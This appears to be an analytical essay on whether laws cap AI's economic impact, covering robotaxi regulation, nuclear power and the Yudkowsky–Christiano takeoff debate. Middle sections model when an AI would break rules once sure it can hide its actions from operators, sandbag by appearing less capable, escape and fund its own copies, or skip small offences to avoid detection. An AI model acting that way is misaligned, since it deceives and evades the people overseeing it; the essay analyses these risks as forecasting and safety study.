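Nevada allowed self-driving cars on public roads in June 2011, several years before the technology was really available, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026). The delay there was at first technical. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

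By November 2026 Waymo operated in parts of 15 American cities. Its Los Angeles service area covered 210 square miles before the company added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Riders still could not take a Waymo to the city's main airport. An airport representative had said that Waymo would have to wait for a new passenger train, which construction problems have delayed for years.

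In Washington, D.C., the law is holding back self-driving cars. Companies may test them there only with a human behind the wheel, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, and Waymo had driven more than 300,000 test miles in the city by July 2026. A bill that would have let each company run up to 200 cars without drivers failed in committee on a 3–3 vote in November 2026, largely because of fears about jobs, according to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*.

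New York has taken a similar course. Zipper (2026) reports in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that the state's governor withdrew a proposal for commercial robotaxi service in February, and that a trial of eight Waymo cars in New York City lapsed on 31 March. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that a union of app-based drivers persuaded Massachusetts's governor to drop a similar provision.

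Regulators sometimes refuse permission because the technology is not good enough. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, including in states that had not barred it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators were also examining why the company's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after a software update meant to prevent them.

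Waymo's overall safety record looks better than this list suggests. Ibrahim cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research that found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than with human drivers. But PBS reports that the same institute has complained that most other companies don't disclose how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record therefore doesn't settle whether a city should admit its rivals.

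The law therefore explains why Waymo carries passengers in Los Angeles but not in Washington. It explains much less about why the service arrived when it did or why it covers only part of the city. Even if every state and city lifted its restrictions, Waymo would still have to build cars, set up depots and fix the faults that took its cars off the freeways.

### Would the rules survive a very large gain?

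Dourado's examples come from a period when new technology helped the economy grow by about 2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could do most human work and make possible "explosive" growth, which they define as at least 30 percent a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 2 percent is 22 percent larger, while one growing at 30 percent is nearly fourteen times as large. A government that kept rules blocking such growth would give up far more than any government has by restricting housing or supersonic flight.

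Their review of nine objections to explosive growth concludes that regulation is "unlikely" to block it. They take the objection seriously because training advanced AI requires huge amounts of computing power and data, which makes it easier to find and restrict, and because a visible disaster might frighten governments into acting. But they expect strong incentives to remove or evade the rules, and they think a lasting restriction would need cooperation across most of the world. Their conclusion is about restrictions that last several decades, and they accept that regulation may delay AI's effects.

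Enforcement should also become harder as training gets cheaper. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given kind of model falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. A government could watch a few large companies fairly easily, but it would need far more surveillance to watch everyone who could spend $10,000 on a training run.

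Clancy doubted that these pressures would be enough. He listed rules on car sales, building, new drugs and autonomous aircraft, and licences for jobs such as medicine, accounting and plumbing. He expected governments to update them eventually, through slow democratic politics. He thought no single rule would prevent explosive growth, but that rules would add to shortages of materials, data and time. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that very capable AI would bring a decade of growth at ten times the usual rate, while Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance.

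Clancy also found a circularity in the argument that rules will yield. The politics change only once AI is powerful enough to promise enormous growth, but if rules and other bottlenecks keep the early gains small, voters may never see a reason to repeal the rules. *Muddling Along* adds that policymakers don't know AI will deliver such growth, only that its promoters say so, as promoters of other technologies have. In Washington, councilmembers voted no even though they had safety figures from cars already on the road.

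Competition between governments could lead them to loosen their rules, because one permissive country might show the others the benefits they were forgoing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Erdil and Besiroglu point to an older case, in which England banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

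Competition has been weaker among American cities and states. Driverless-car bills had failed in both Maryland and Virginia by July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), although a business leader quoted in Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* warned that one or the other would take the lead if Washington hesitated. Taxi services are also local, so allowing them to go driverless in Virginia would not give anyone a driverless ride across Washington. A software company, however, can sell to customers in Washington from anywhere unless the law stops it.

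### Nuclear power in the United States

Rules can restrict a valuable technology for a long time. In 1973 the United States Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. American utilities finished some older projects, but they completed no reactor begun after 1978 until Vogtle Unit 3 in 2023.

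*Muddling Along*, which gives these figures, attributes the gap between forecast and outcome to regulators adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. But the demand for electricity and the cost of borrowing also affect whether a utility builds a reactor, so the figures alone can't show how much of the gap regulation caused.

More surprisingly, the essay claims that progress did not simply move abroad. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. The essay's explanation is that invention in most industries depends on a few places with the right mix of skills, money and institutions, which is hard to recreate elsewhere. Other countries can copy a finished technology much more easily than they can continue developing it. England's failed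 export bans fit this pattern because they covered machines that already existed.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power. AI could bring military advantage as well as wealth, and arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. *Muddling Along* interprets this record differently, noting that only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could.

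Governments could well slow AI development for decades if they acted early and together, because it depends on a few companies and chip suppliers. A capable system that already existed as software would be harder to contain. In either case, the rest of society could carry on, as the American economy did with few new nuclear reactors.

### Where permission is the main limit

If every rule lapsed overnight, the largest early changes would probably be in housing and energy, where many people already know what they want to build but can't get permission to build it. Construction would still take months or years. Some cities would get driverless taxis quickly, and some medicines would reach patients earlier.

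Professional licensing holds back AI's effects less than the number of licences suggests. A licence usually restricts who may give advice or sign a document, but a lawyer may already use AI to draft it. Licensing therefore limits how many clients can use AI instead of a lawyer, but it doesn't stop each lawyer from using AI to serve more clients.

Relaxing legal limits on AI would hardly change software, advertising, routine administration and much other office work, because few laws forbid the use of AI there now. *Muddling Along* puts the whole American information sector, including traditional media, at 5.5 percent of the economy, but this understates how much work can already use AI legally. Hospitals and housebuilders also employ people to write reports, keep accounts and answer customers. If AI use in these jobs remains low, cost, reliability and the need to reorganise work are more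 likely reasons than law.

The premise therefore fits best in industries that build things, treat patients or transport people. An AI would also find it hard to profit from ignoring the law in these industries. If it ignored planning rules, for example, it would still need land, materials and builders, and neighbours would see the construction.

The AI Futures Project pointed out that AI research is only lightly regulated. AI could therefore become much more capable while the rules for housing, medicine and transport still limited its effects there.

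## Why might effects jump once an AI can act without permission?

If AI improves while the law limits what anyone may do with it, the gap between its abilities and its effects will widen. Yudkowsky argues that this gap will close suddenly, when some system can act without asking anyone. He made the argument in his 2021 reply to Christiano and defended it in the online conversation that followed. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains both. He did not number his premises, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

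1. Laws, licences and approvals cap what AI can change, because most large economic gains depend on doing things that require permission.
2. While the cap holds, better AI adds little.
3. Some later AI will be able to act without approval.
4. For that AI, the whole cap stops binding at once.
5. World output therefore stays near its trend until that AI acts, and then breaks from it.

In Yudkowsky's vaccine example, the steps after design limit how quickly a vaccine can arrive. If design takes a day and the other steps take the rest of a year, cutting design to an hour would shorten the year by about a quarter of one percent. An AI that could skip all the other steps would shorten it by more than 99 percent. Yudkowsky expects improvements like faster design to keep making little difference until an AI is capable enough to "bypass bureaucracy".

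His other main example is housing. He argues that governments could already double economic output by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but they forbid both, and they will forbid AIs to build houses too. He makes the same argument about translation: flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but it would remove only the language barrier to trade and migration, and the legal barriers would remain.

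Yudkowsky returned to housing a week later, in a discussion with Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He said there might be a strange period of two years or three months with "half-genius systems running around" that still would not be allowed to build houses. After that, the AGI "starts its own economy instead". So he expects an AI that doesn't need planning permission because it is no longer building for human customers, rather than a building boom once the rules are relaxed.

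### From technology to ability to impact

Christiano expects slightly weaker AI to come before extremely powerful AI, and he infers that its effects would be almost as large. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker AI will come first but rejects the inference. He argues that the effects will jump if there is a break in technological progress, in the abilities that result from it, or in the world's response to those abilities.

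He illustrates two of these with AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. The second version was sharply better than the first and became good enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's shape. But as of 2021, he said, neither version had much effect outside the laboratory, because drug development was held up by other things. Christiano replied that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was small.

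A fixed legal limit could turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose the amount that AI could add to an industry doubles every year, but the law allows it to add no more than two units.

| Year | What AI could add | What the law allows | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | the limit no longer binds | 32 |

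In the sixth year AI's ability doubles, as it does every year, but its effect rises sixteenfold. A limit that holds longer produces a larger jump. If legislators doubled the limit each year, there would be no jump, so the argument depends on the rules staying fixed while AI improves.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence for the gap between technology and impact is weaker. He asks where to find the earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the earlier cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But nobody can measure a percentage of ideas, and one company can rise abruptly while its industry grows steadily. He at least partly concedes this when he says that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most advanced product.

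Bitcoin is a better example of getting past a rule. In Yudkowsky's view, improvements succeed in the modern economy only if they are large enough to get around the bureaucracy. A slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been worthless because e-gold was illegal. Bitcoin succeeded because regulators took too long to try to stop it. It still took more than a decade to reach the trillion-dollar scale he mentions, so escaping a rule did not make its effects immediate.

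### When would an AI act without permission?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to break a rule will do so only once it is very certain of hiding the full meaning of its actions from its operators. If it expects to hide only 95 percent of that meaning, it will do nothing, because it would be caught. The difference in ability between the two cases could be tiny, and he suggests that only two hours might separate them.

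He gives no formula, but a standard calculation from decision theory captures the idea. Suppose an AI gains *G* if an unauthorised action succeeds, loses *L* if it fails, and gets 0 if it complies with the rules. If *p* is its chance of success, the expected value of acting is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is greater than 0 only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 90 percent, so raising the chance of success from 89 to 91 percent reverses the AI's behaviour. At 89 percent, the expected value is 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10 and the AI complies, but at 91 percent it is 0.91 − 0.81 = +0.10 and the AI acts.

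The threshold depends on how bad failure is compared with how good success is.

| Loss from failure, if success is worth 1 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Yudkowsky's AI belongs near the bottom of this table. It expects that if its operators caught it, they would shut it down or retrain it, and it would then achieve none of its goals.

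An AI may also be able to achieve part of its aims by staying within the rules. If that is worth *C*, the threshold rises to (*L* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *C* at 0.5 in the example above, the AI would need a 95 percent chance of success. With *C* at 1 or more, it would never act, because even certain success would be no better than complying.

An AI past its threshold may still prefer to wait. If it has a 91 percent chance of success today and expects a 99 percent chance next year, acting now is worth 0.10 and acting next year is worth 0.90. It would do better to wait unless it thought the chance of somebody replacing it in the meantime was above about 89 percent. Alexander gives a similar example in Astral Codex Ten. An AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to wait a year while appearing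 less capable than it is. Economic growth would be lower than expected that year because the AI would hold back useful work.

Waiting therefore makes the eventual jump larger. But the AI might act as early as it could, even with a poor chance of success, if it expected its developers to release a successor with different goals or to improve their security faster than its own abilities improve.

### Copies of one model

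People who share a goal rarely act at the same time, because they differ in courage, information and what they stand to lose. Suppose each of 1,000 people would break a rule if the chance of success passed some threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. If the chance rises from 89 to 91 percent, about 40 more of them will break the rule.

If 1,000 copies of one AI model all have a threshold of 90 percent, the same change takes the number of copies past it from zero to 1,000. The copies are like David's farms would be if every farm were the same size. A company can also install an improved model everywhere on the same day, so every copy could pass the threshold together.

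Copies of a model are less alike in practice than this suggests. They have different tasks, instructions, information and access to other computers. A copy that answers customers' questions has little chance of succeeding at anything its operators forbid, while one that manages a company's servers may have a much better chance. Many models also give varied answers to the same prompt, because the software picks each word partly at random. These differences would lead copies to act at different times.

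The copies' actions also affect one another. If one copy tries too early and fails, its operators may tighten security everywhere, which lowers the others' chances. Some actions might succeed only if many copies took part, so each copy's decision would depend on what it expected the others to do, as in Granovetter's riot. Copies of one model might predict one another more easily than strangers can, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require them to cooperate, because a single system would be enough if it were capable enough.

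### How much of the economy do the rules cap?

The most direct objections were to the premise that rules cap AI's effects. Yudkowsky asked what AI could improve, given that regulation dominates the cost of aircraft, medicine and houses. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some places would refuse to let people build these things, but the whole world probably wouldn't.

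Yudkowsky answered that every developed country rejects open borders, and that regulators around the world make the same mistakes more uniformly than they could on purpose. But open borders are a poor comparison for factories, because most governments try to attract factories. A country that accepts one its neighbour turned away gains jobs and tax revenue.

In the discussion with Cotra, Christiano said he did not understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare. He argued that nobody expects explosive growth to begin there, because both are slow to change. He was more interested in the industry that makes chips, builds data centres and powers them, which already had sales of hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra added that huge gains could come from mostly unregulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping.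 Google was already using AI to manage the workload of its own chips, and no regulator had objected.

Yudkowsky conceded some of this. If making computing hardware were 2.5 percent of world output and quadrupled, total output would rise by only 7.5 percent, but he said such a change would start to look like part of a rapid takeoff. He also said that an AI-driven expansion of the whole chip industry, with no other bottlenecks, would matter more than anything he usually imagines happening in the economy beforehand.

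The most detailed objection came from Carl Shulman, who researches the economics and risks of advanced AI. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said he did not believe that "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts". He went through the official breakdown of the American economy by industry and found large opportunities that the law already allowed in 2021.

| Industry | Rough annual size in 2021 | What the law already allowed |
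|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories, where robots are cheap and able enough |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI in sales and management |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | Around $1 trillion | Taking orders and tracking stock |
| Software | Nearly $0.5 trillion | Almost any use of AI in writing code |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Robots, limited mainly by their software |

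He thought AI could also raise output in heavily regulated fields by helping licensed professionals serve more clients and helping builders build permitted houses more cheaply. He estimated that large numbers of very persuasive chatbots, used for sales, coaching and similar work, would be enough to more than double output.

Yudkowsky replied that the same style of reasoning would have wrongly predicted in early 2020 that some country would let companies build vaccine factories and sell doses well before American approval, and that the results would shame other regulators into following. Shulman pointed out that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of industries, and that he had correctly bet on unusually fast approval. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman's list of opportunities came with no way to judge how much disaster to expect. Shulman answered that past growth already reflects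 a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI's effects would still be very large after the usual discount for it.

Shulman's case against the premise as Yudkowsky states it is stronger than Yudkowsky's case for it. But output could still stay near its trend, as Yudkowsky expects, if cost, unreliability and the need to reorganise limit the use of AI where the law allows it.

The effect of an AI acting without permission depends on why adoption is slow. If firms leave AI unused because it makes too many mistakes, they will adopt it as it gets more reliable, without anyone breaking a rule. If they are slow to retrain their staff, an AI that ignores the law still can't make them hurry. This objection wouldn't apply to an AI that ran its own factories with its own machines. It would not need human customers, staff or regulators, so it could escape all these delays at once. But this would be much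 harder than getting around a regulator, so the jump would come later.

### A race between approval and escape

Even where rules do hold AI back, people may approve its use before any AI can ignore the rules. Suppose a useful application takes *D* years to win approval and spread, and *T* years pass between the first AI that can do the job and the first that can act without permission. If *T* is shorter than *D*, the application will have had little effect by the time an AI can act without permission. If *T* is longer, the application will already have spread with permission by then.

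Yudkowsky expects *T* to be short. He told Christiano that the company that ends the world will be able to use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world will end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano thought self-driving cars would probably be in wide use by then, so the company would only have to improve existing cars. Yudkowsky agreed that ten years would be enough for many countries to approve self-driving cars.

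Waymo's growth shows that this barrier partly gave way within five years of that conversation, at least in some American cities. The example is therefore weaker now, although someone who expects *T* to be a few months could still use others. The time between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable depends on AI's abilities, so it can't be estimated from how fast regulators act.

Christiano accepted that a delay in permission could cause a jump. He thought a "hard takeoff", his term for a very sudden jump, was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. In that scenario, the jump happens because people change their minds, and the AI may not have broken any rule.

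He also asked Yudkowsky why there were so few signs of such jumps already. If a system that can end the world could appear without warning, he argued, then products that earn $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning too. He came to understand that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent this. The permission argument explains why sudden profits have not preceded the predicted catastrophe, but it makes Yudkowsky's forecast harder to test, because he expects to see "business as usual" until almost the end.

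In comments below the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for figures that would separate their views. Christiano would not be very surprised if a technology that cost $1 billion a year to develop went from no profit to $1 billion of profit in a year, but he would be astonished if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky had told Christiano and colleagues that an outside observer should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano's view once spending on single AGI projects passed $50 billion.

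### Partial enforcement and early mistakes

The effects of an AI that can act without permission might rise in steps, as it gets past one barrier at a time. The claim that the whole cap gives way at once assumes that rules either stop an AI or don't, but most enforcement is a matter of degree. Regulators inspect some firms and miss others, courts impose fines of different sizes, and officials ignore small offences. Different people also hold different permissions, so an AI that could enter a hospital's computers without consent still could not make the doctors there prescribe an unapproved drug.

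Whether an AI commits small offences before large ones depends on how people punish them. If the penalty for a small offence is small, say a loss of 0.25 for a gain of 1, the AI needs only a 20 percent chance of success to break even. It would start committing small offences long before it tried a large one, which would give its operators plenty of warning. But if operators shut down any AI they catch in any offence, a small offence might bring a gain of 0.1 and risk the full loss of 9. It would then require a 98.9 percent chance of success, while a large offence with a gain of 1 would still require 90 percent. An AI that reasoned this way would skip the small offences. Severe punishment could therefore deter small offences but also remove an early warning of large ones.

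AI systems may also misjudge their chances of success. Suppose 1,000 systems each act when they estimate their chance at 90 percent or more, and their estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

| True chance of success | Systems that act | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 70% | 23 | 7 |
| 80% | 159 | 32 |
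| 90% | 500 | 50 |

The rise is now gradual instead of sudden. Some systems act when their true chance of success is well below 90 percent, and their failures would alert people while most other systems were still complying. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI waits until it is certain, holds only if the AI can judge its own chances well. An AI that is very good at programming but predicts people's reactions poorly could easily act too soon.

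The table assumes that each system makes its own mistakes. Copies of one model may share the same mistake, in which case either all of them act or none do. If all 1,000 copies overestimated their chance of success by 20 percentage points, they would all act when their true chance was 70 percent. The change would be sudden, but about 300 copies would fail if their attempts were independent, and people would almost certainly notice.

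Early failures help only if people respond to them, and Yudkowsky doubts they will. He expects that when an AI first avoids doing things its operators would object to, most operators will be pleased that it has learned what they dislike. A few may recognise the danger and pause, but he thinks they would fail to fix the problem and someone else would go ahead.

### Ability without a motive

The argument so far does not explain why an AI would want to act without permission. In the discussion with Cotra, Christiano said that being "smart enough to foom fast", where "foom" means an AI's very rapid improvement of itself, is quite different from wanting to foom. He thought an AI must reach some minimum level of ability before it makes sense to ask what it wants, but that this level is probably not hard to reach.

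In the decision rule, motive is part of *G*, the gain from success. If an AI gains nothing from an unauthorised action, *G* is 0 and the threshold is 100 percent. If it counts the lack of permission as a loss in itself, *G* may be negative, and it will comply however sure it is of succeeding. The 90 percent threshold applies only to an AI that already wants something it isn't permitted to get.

In other work, Yudkowsky explains why he expects such a motive. He thinks developers don't know how to give a very capable AI the goals they intend, and that almost any other goals would be easier to achieve without human interference. Anyone who thinks developers can solve this problem has grounds to reject the conclusion, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

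A criminal or a government might also order an AI to break into someone else's systems. The AI's own aims would then matter less, and the threshold for acting would depend on how much the people giving the orders feared being caught. That fear varies from person to person, so this kind of misuse would probably grow more gradually than a change in behaviour shared by identical copies of an AI.

### What kind of jump?

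An AI that no longer needed permission would still have to move matter around. Yudkowsky expects it to invent nanotechnology, molecular-scale machines that can build other machines, including copies of themselves. It would then no longer depend on human factories. Whether such machines are possible, and how quickly an AI could design them without a long series of experiments, depends on physics and engineering, not on whether the AI obeys the law.

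If the machines did work, the speed of the jump would depend on how fast they copied themselves. Turning one gram of machinery into about a billion tonnes takes 50 doublings, which would take 50 days at one doubling a day or 50 years at one a year. At the slower rate, people would have decades to notice and respond after the AI had escaped every rule. Christiano thinks fast physical change is very difficult, so in the fastest scenario he finds plausible, it comes only after AI software has improved enormously.

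The jump also may not look like economic growth, since Yudkowsky mainly expects ordinary growth until everyone dies. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend because it sums many processes that limit one another, but an AI that builds its own industry could leave the trend with nothing to pull it back. Alexander notes that output would show a surge only if someone found a way to value what AIs make for their own purposes after wiping out humanity.

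An AI could also seize existing wealth or infrastructure while total output hardly changed, so the conclusion that output "breaks from its trend" is too narrow. Yudkowsky is predicting a sudden change in who, or what, controls the future, and he uses the trend in output to explain why people will not see it coming.

### What Yudkowsky does not claim

He allows that AI might earn money before the jump. In his exchange with Christiano, he said someone might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, because translation is largely unregulated. He could also imagine a much better version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and a $100 billion industry in romantic chatbots. If he had to bet on a sudden rise in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated product like these. He later added that self-driving cars might earn $10 billion a year in some less regulated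 niche.

Yudkowsky allows that large growth could happen beforehand. In one scenario he described, a group uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing, and world output doubles over four years. Christiano's test would then count the takeoff as slow. Yudkowsky thinks this scenario is unlikely and would change little, since an AGI could still kill everyone afterwards.

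For the same reason, he expects that removing the rules would make people richer by the time AGI arrives, but no safer. He told Christiano and colleagues that a world with open borders and without tight limits on housing and medicine might well double its output before AGI. People there would already be building new cities for cars that can handle 99 percent of road situations, with fences to keep everyone else off the roads.

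Yudkowsky also expects a jump for reasons other than permission. When Christiano suggested that regulation explained why Yudkowsky did not expect sudden profits, Yudkowsky agreed but added that the AI that ends the world might be the first to reason in a truly general way, or the first whose self-improvement feeds on itself, as a nuclear chain reaction does. Alexander therefore calls the arguments about regulation and lying low "contingent" disagreements, and treats the nature of AI progress as the deeper one. Someone could agree with Shulman about regulation and still expect a sudden takeoff because of self-improvement.

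## Which threshold models produce a jump, and how fast?

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The simple mathematics behind this comparison also describes AI systems that pay for their own copies. Economists use related models for research that speeds up later research, and for work held up by its slowest step. In each model, a small change in a cause can eventually make a very large difference to the outcome, but this may take anywhere from seconds to centuries.

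### Chain reactions

In a nuclear pile, as physicists called the first reactors, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new events that each event causes. If *k* is 0.9, one event causes 0.9 others on average, those cause 0.81 more, and so on. Counting the first event, the total is:

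1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

That comes to 10 events when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the chain grows until it runs out of fuel or somebody stops it.

Christiano had argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that feedback doesn't work that way even in simple models, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He is right that the two chain reactions end up far apart, since the first dies out and the second keeps growing, but they separate slowly. If both start with 1,000 events per cycle, then after 100 cycles the first has about 905 per cycle and the second about 1,105.

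| Cycles completed | Events per cycle if *k* is 0.999 | Events per cycle if *k* is 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 693 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 148,000 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 22 million |

A quantity that grows by a factor of *k* each cycle doubles in ln 2/ln *k* cycles, which is about 693 when *k* is 1.001, 70 when it is 1.01, 7 when it is 1.1 and 1 when it is 2. When *k* is 1.001, doubling takes 0.7 seconds if a cycle lasts a thousandth of a second, almost two years if it lasts a day, and 58 years if it lasts a month. Operators have time to control even a nuclear reactor that is just above the threshold, because a small share of its neutrons emerge seconds after the rest.

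Yudkowsky bases his argument about timing on an analogy with human history. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution. He infers that an AI mediocre at self-improvement might precede a great one by a month, or perhaps an hour. But the two processes are very different, and the analogy doesn't measure either the length of an AI's cycle or how far above 1 its *k* would be.

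A chain close to the threshold usually gives some warning. If outside causes start a steady number of new chains each cycle, activity settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times that number, so it rises tenfold as *k* goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and tenfold again by 0.999. The warning comes only if *k* rises slowly. If a single change took *k* from 0.9 to 1.5, activity would go straight from stable to doubling every 1.7 cycles. Random fluctuations can also carry a system over a threshold it seemed safely below. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses when such fluctuations would cause sudden, large-scale transitions with extreme damage.

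A single event may also fail to start a lasting chain even when *k* is above 1, because its first few successors may happen to cause nothing. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, one event starts a lasting chain about once in 500 tries when *k* is 1.001, and about four times in five when *k* is 2.

### AI systems that pay for their own copies

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies. Suppose an agent costs $100 a month to run and spends everything it earns on running itself and its copies. If it earns $90 a month, *k* is 0.9 and the population shrinks unless somebody subsidises it. If it earns $110, *k* is 1.1 and the population doubles about every seven months.

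Shutdowns reduce *k*. If people find and stop a tenth of the copies each month, the agent that earns $110 has a *k* of 0.99, and its population slowly dies out. Each copy would need to earn more than $111 for the population to grow. Competition reduces *k* too, because more agents share the same work. If the jobs open to them pay $1 million a month in total, income falls to $100 each once there are 10,000 agents, and growth stops. Starting from one agent, reaching that number would take eight years if *k* stayed at 1.1 until then, but about 13 months if it stayed at 2.

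Permission can raise or lower *k*. An owner can limit the number of copies by keeping the profits. An agent that escaped its owner could spend all its income on copying itself, but many customers and computing suppliers would refuse to deal with it, and people would try to shut it down. Escape would therefore cause rapid growth only if the agent could earn well above its running costs despite these obstacles. A new model that suddenly doubled agents' earnings would produce a much faster rise than one that made them barely profitable.

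The same reasoning applies to physical machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy in which machines can build more machines without human workers. If each machine can build *m* others a year, the economy devotes a share *s* of its output to new machines, and a share *d* of existing machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows by *sm* − *d* a year. With *s* at 20 percent and *d* at 10 percent, the stock grows only if *m* is above 0.5. It grows by only 2 percent a year when *m* is 0.6, but by 90 percent when *m* is 5.

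If *m* stays constant, growth continues at a constant rate. If better technology keeps raising *m*, growth accelerates. A fixed resource such as land would slow growth, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land earned 5 percent of all income and machines earned nearly all the rest, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology improved, so technical progress of 1 percent a year would give growth of 20 percent a year. If machines earned only a third of income, roughly their current share, the same progress would give growth of about 1.5 percent a year.

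### Unapproved agents inside firms

Agents can multiply without earning anything if they create tools that create more tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) models this inside firms whose staff use agents that the IT department has not approved. The agents leave behind scripts, automations and connections to other software. Some of these call an AI model, so they could create further tools without anyone asking them to.

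In the model, each employee who uses an unapproved agent creates *ρ* tools a month. A share *φ* of existing tools can create others, at a rate of *σ* a month each, and the firm retires or abandons a share *δ* of all tools. If *X* is the number of tools and *A* the number of employees using unapproved agents in month *t*, then:

*X*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*(*t*) + *ρA*(*t*)

When *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the number of tools levels off at *ρ*/(*δ* − *σφ*) per employee once everybody uses such agents. When *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the number of tools grows exponentially, even if no more staff start using the agents.

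In the illustrative figures, *ρ* is 0.5 and *σφ* is 0.1. If the firm loses 5 percent of its unapproved tools a month, the number of tools eventually grows by 5 percent a month and doubles every 14 months. If it loses 15 percent a month, the number levels off at 10 per employee, which is still ten times the level without agents. At the lower rate of loss, the average tool lasts 20 months and creates two others in that time, so *k* is 2. Doubling still takes 14 months because each tool takes so long to create another.

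A firm could cross this threshold even if AI did not improve, because *k* rises whenever staff get slower at removing old tools. Staff can deliberately remove only the tools they find, and Canale and Soulis cite a security company's study of its own customers, which estimated that security teams see about a third of the AI in use.

Canale and Soulis's equation explains how unapproved agents could multiply, but it gives no evidence that they are doing so. Canale and Soulis do not claim that any firm is above the threshold, and they know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which these tools create others without a person involved. The equation also leaves out the limits that would slow growth in a real firm, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks.

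### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers to improve AI, but each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing to train a system of a given ability. A simple equation for its growth is:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*ε*

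Here *c* is a constant, and *ε* measures how strongly past progress affects the pace of further progress, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. At an *ε* of 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last, and above 1 each takes less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

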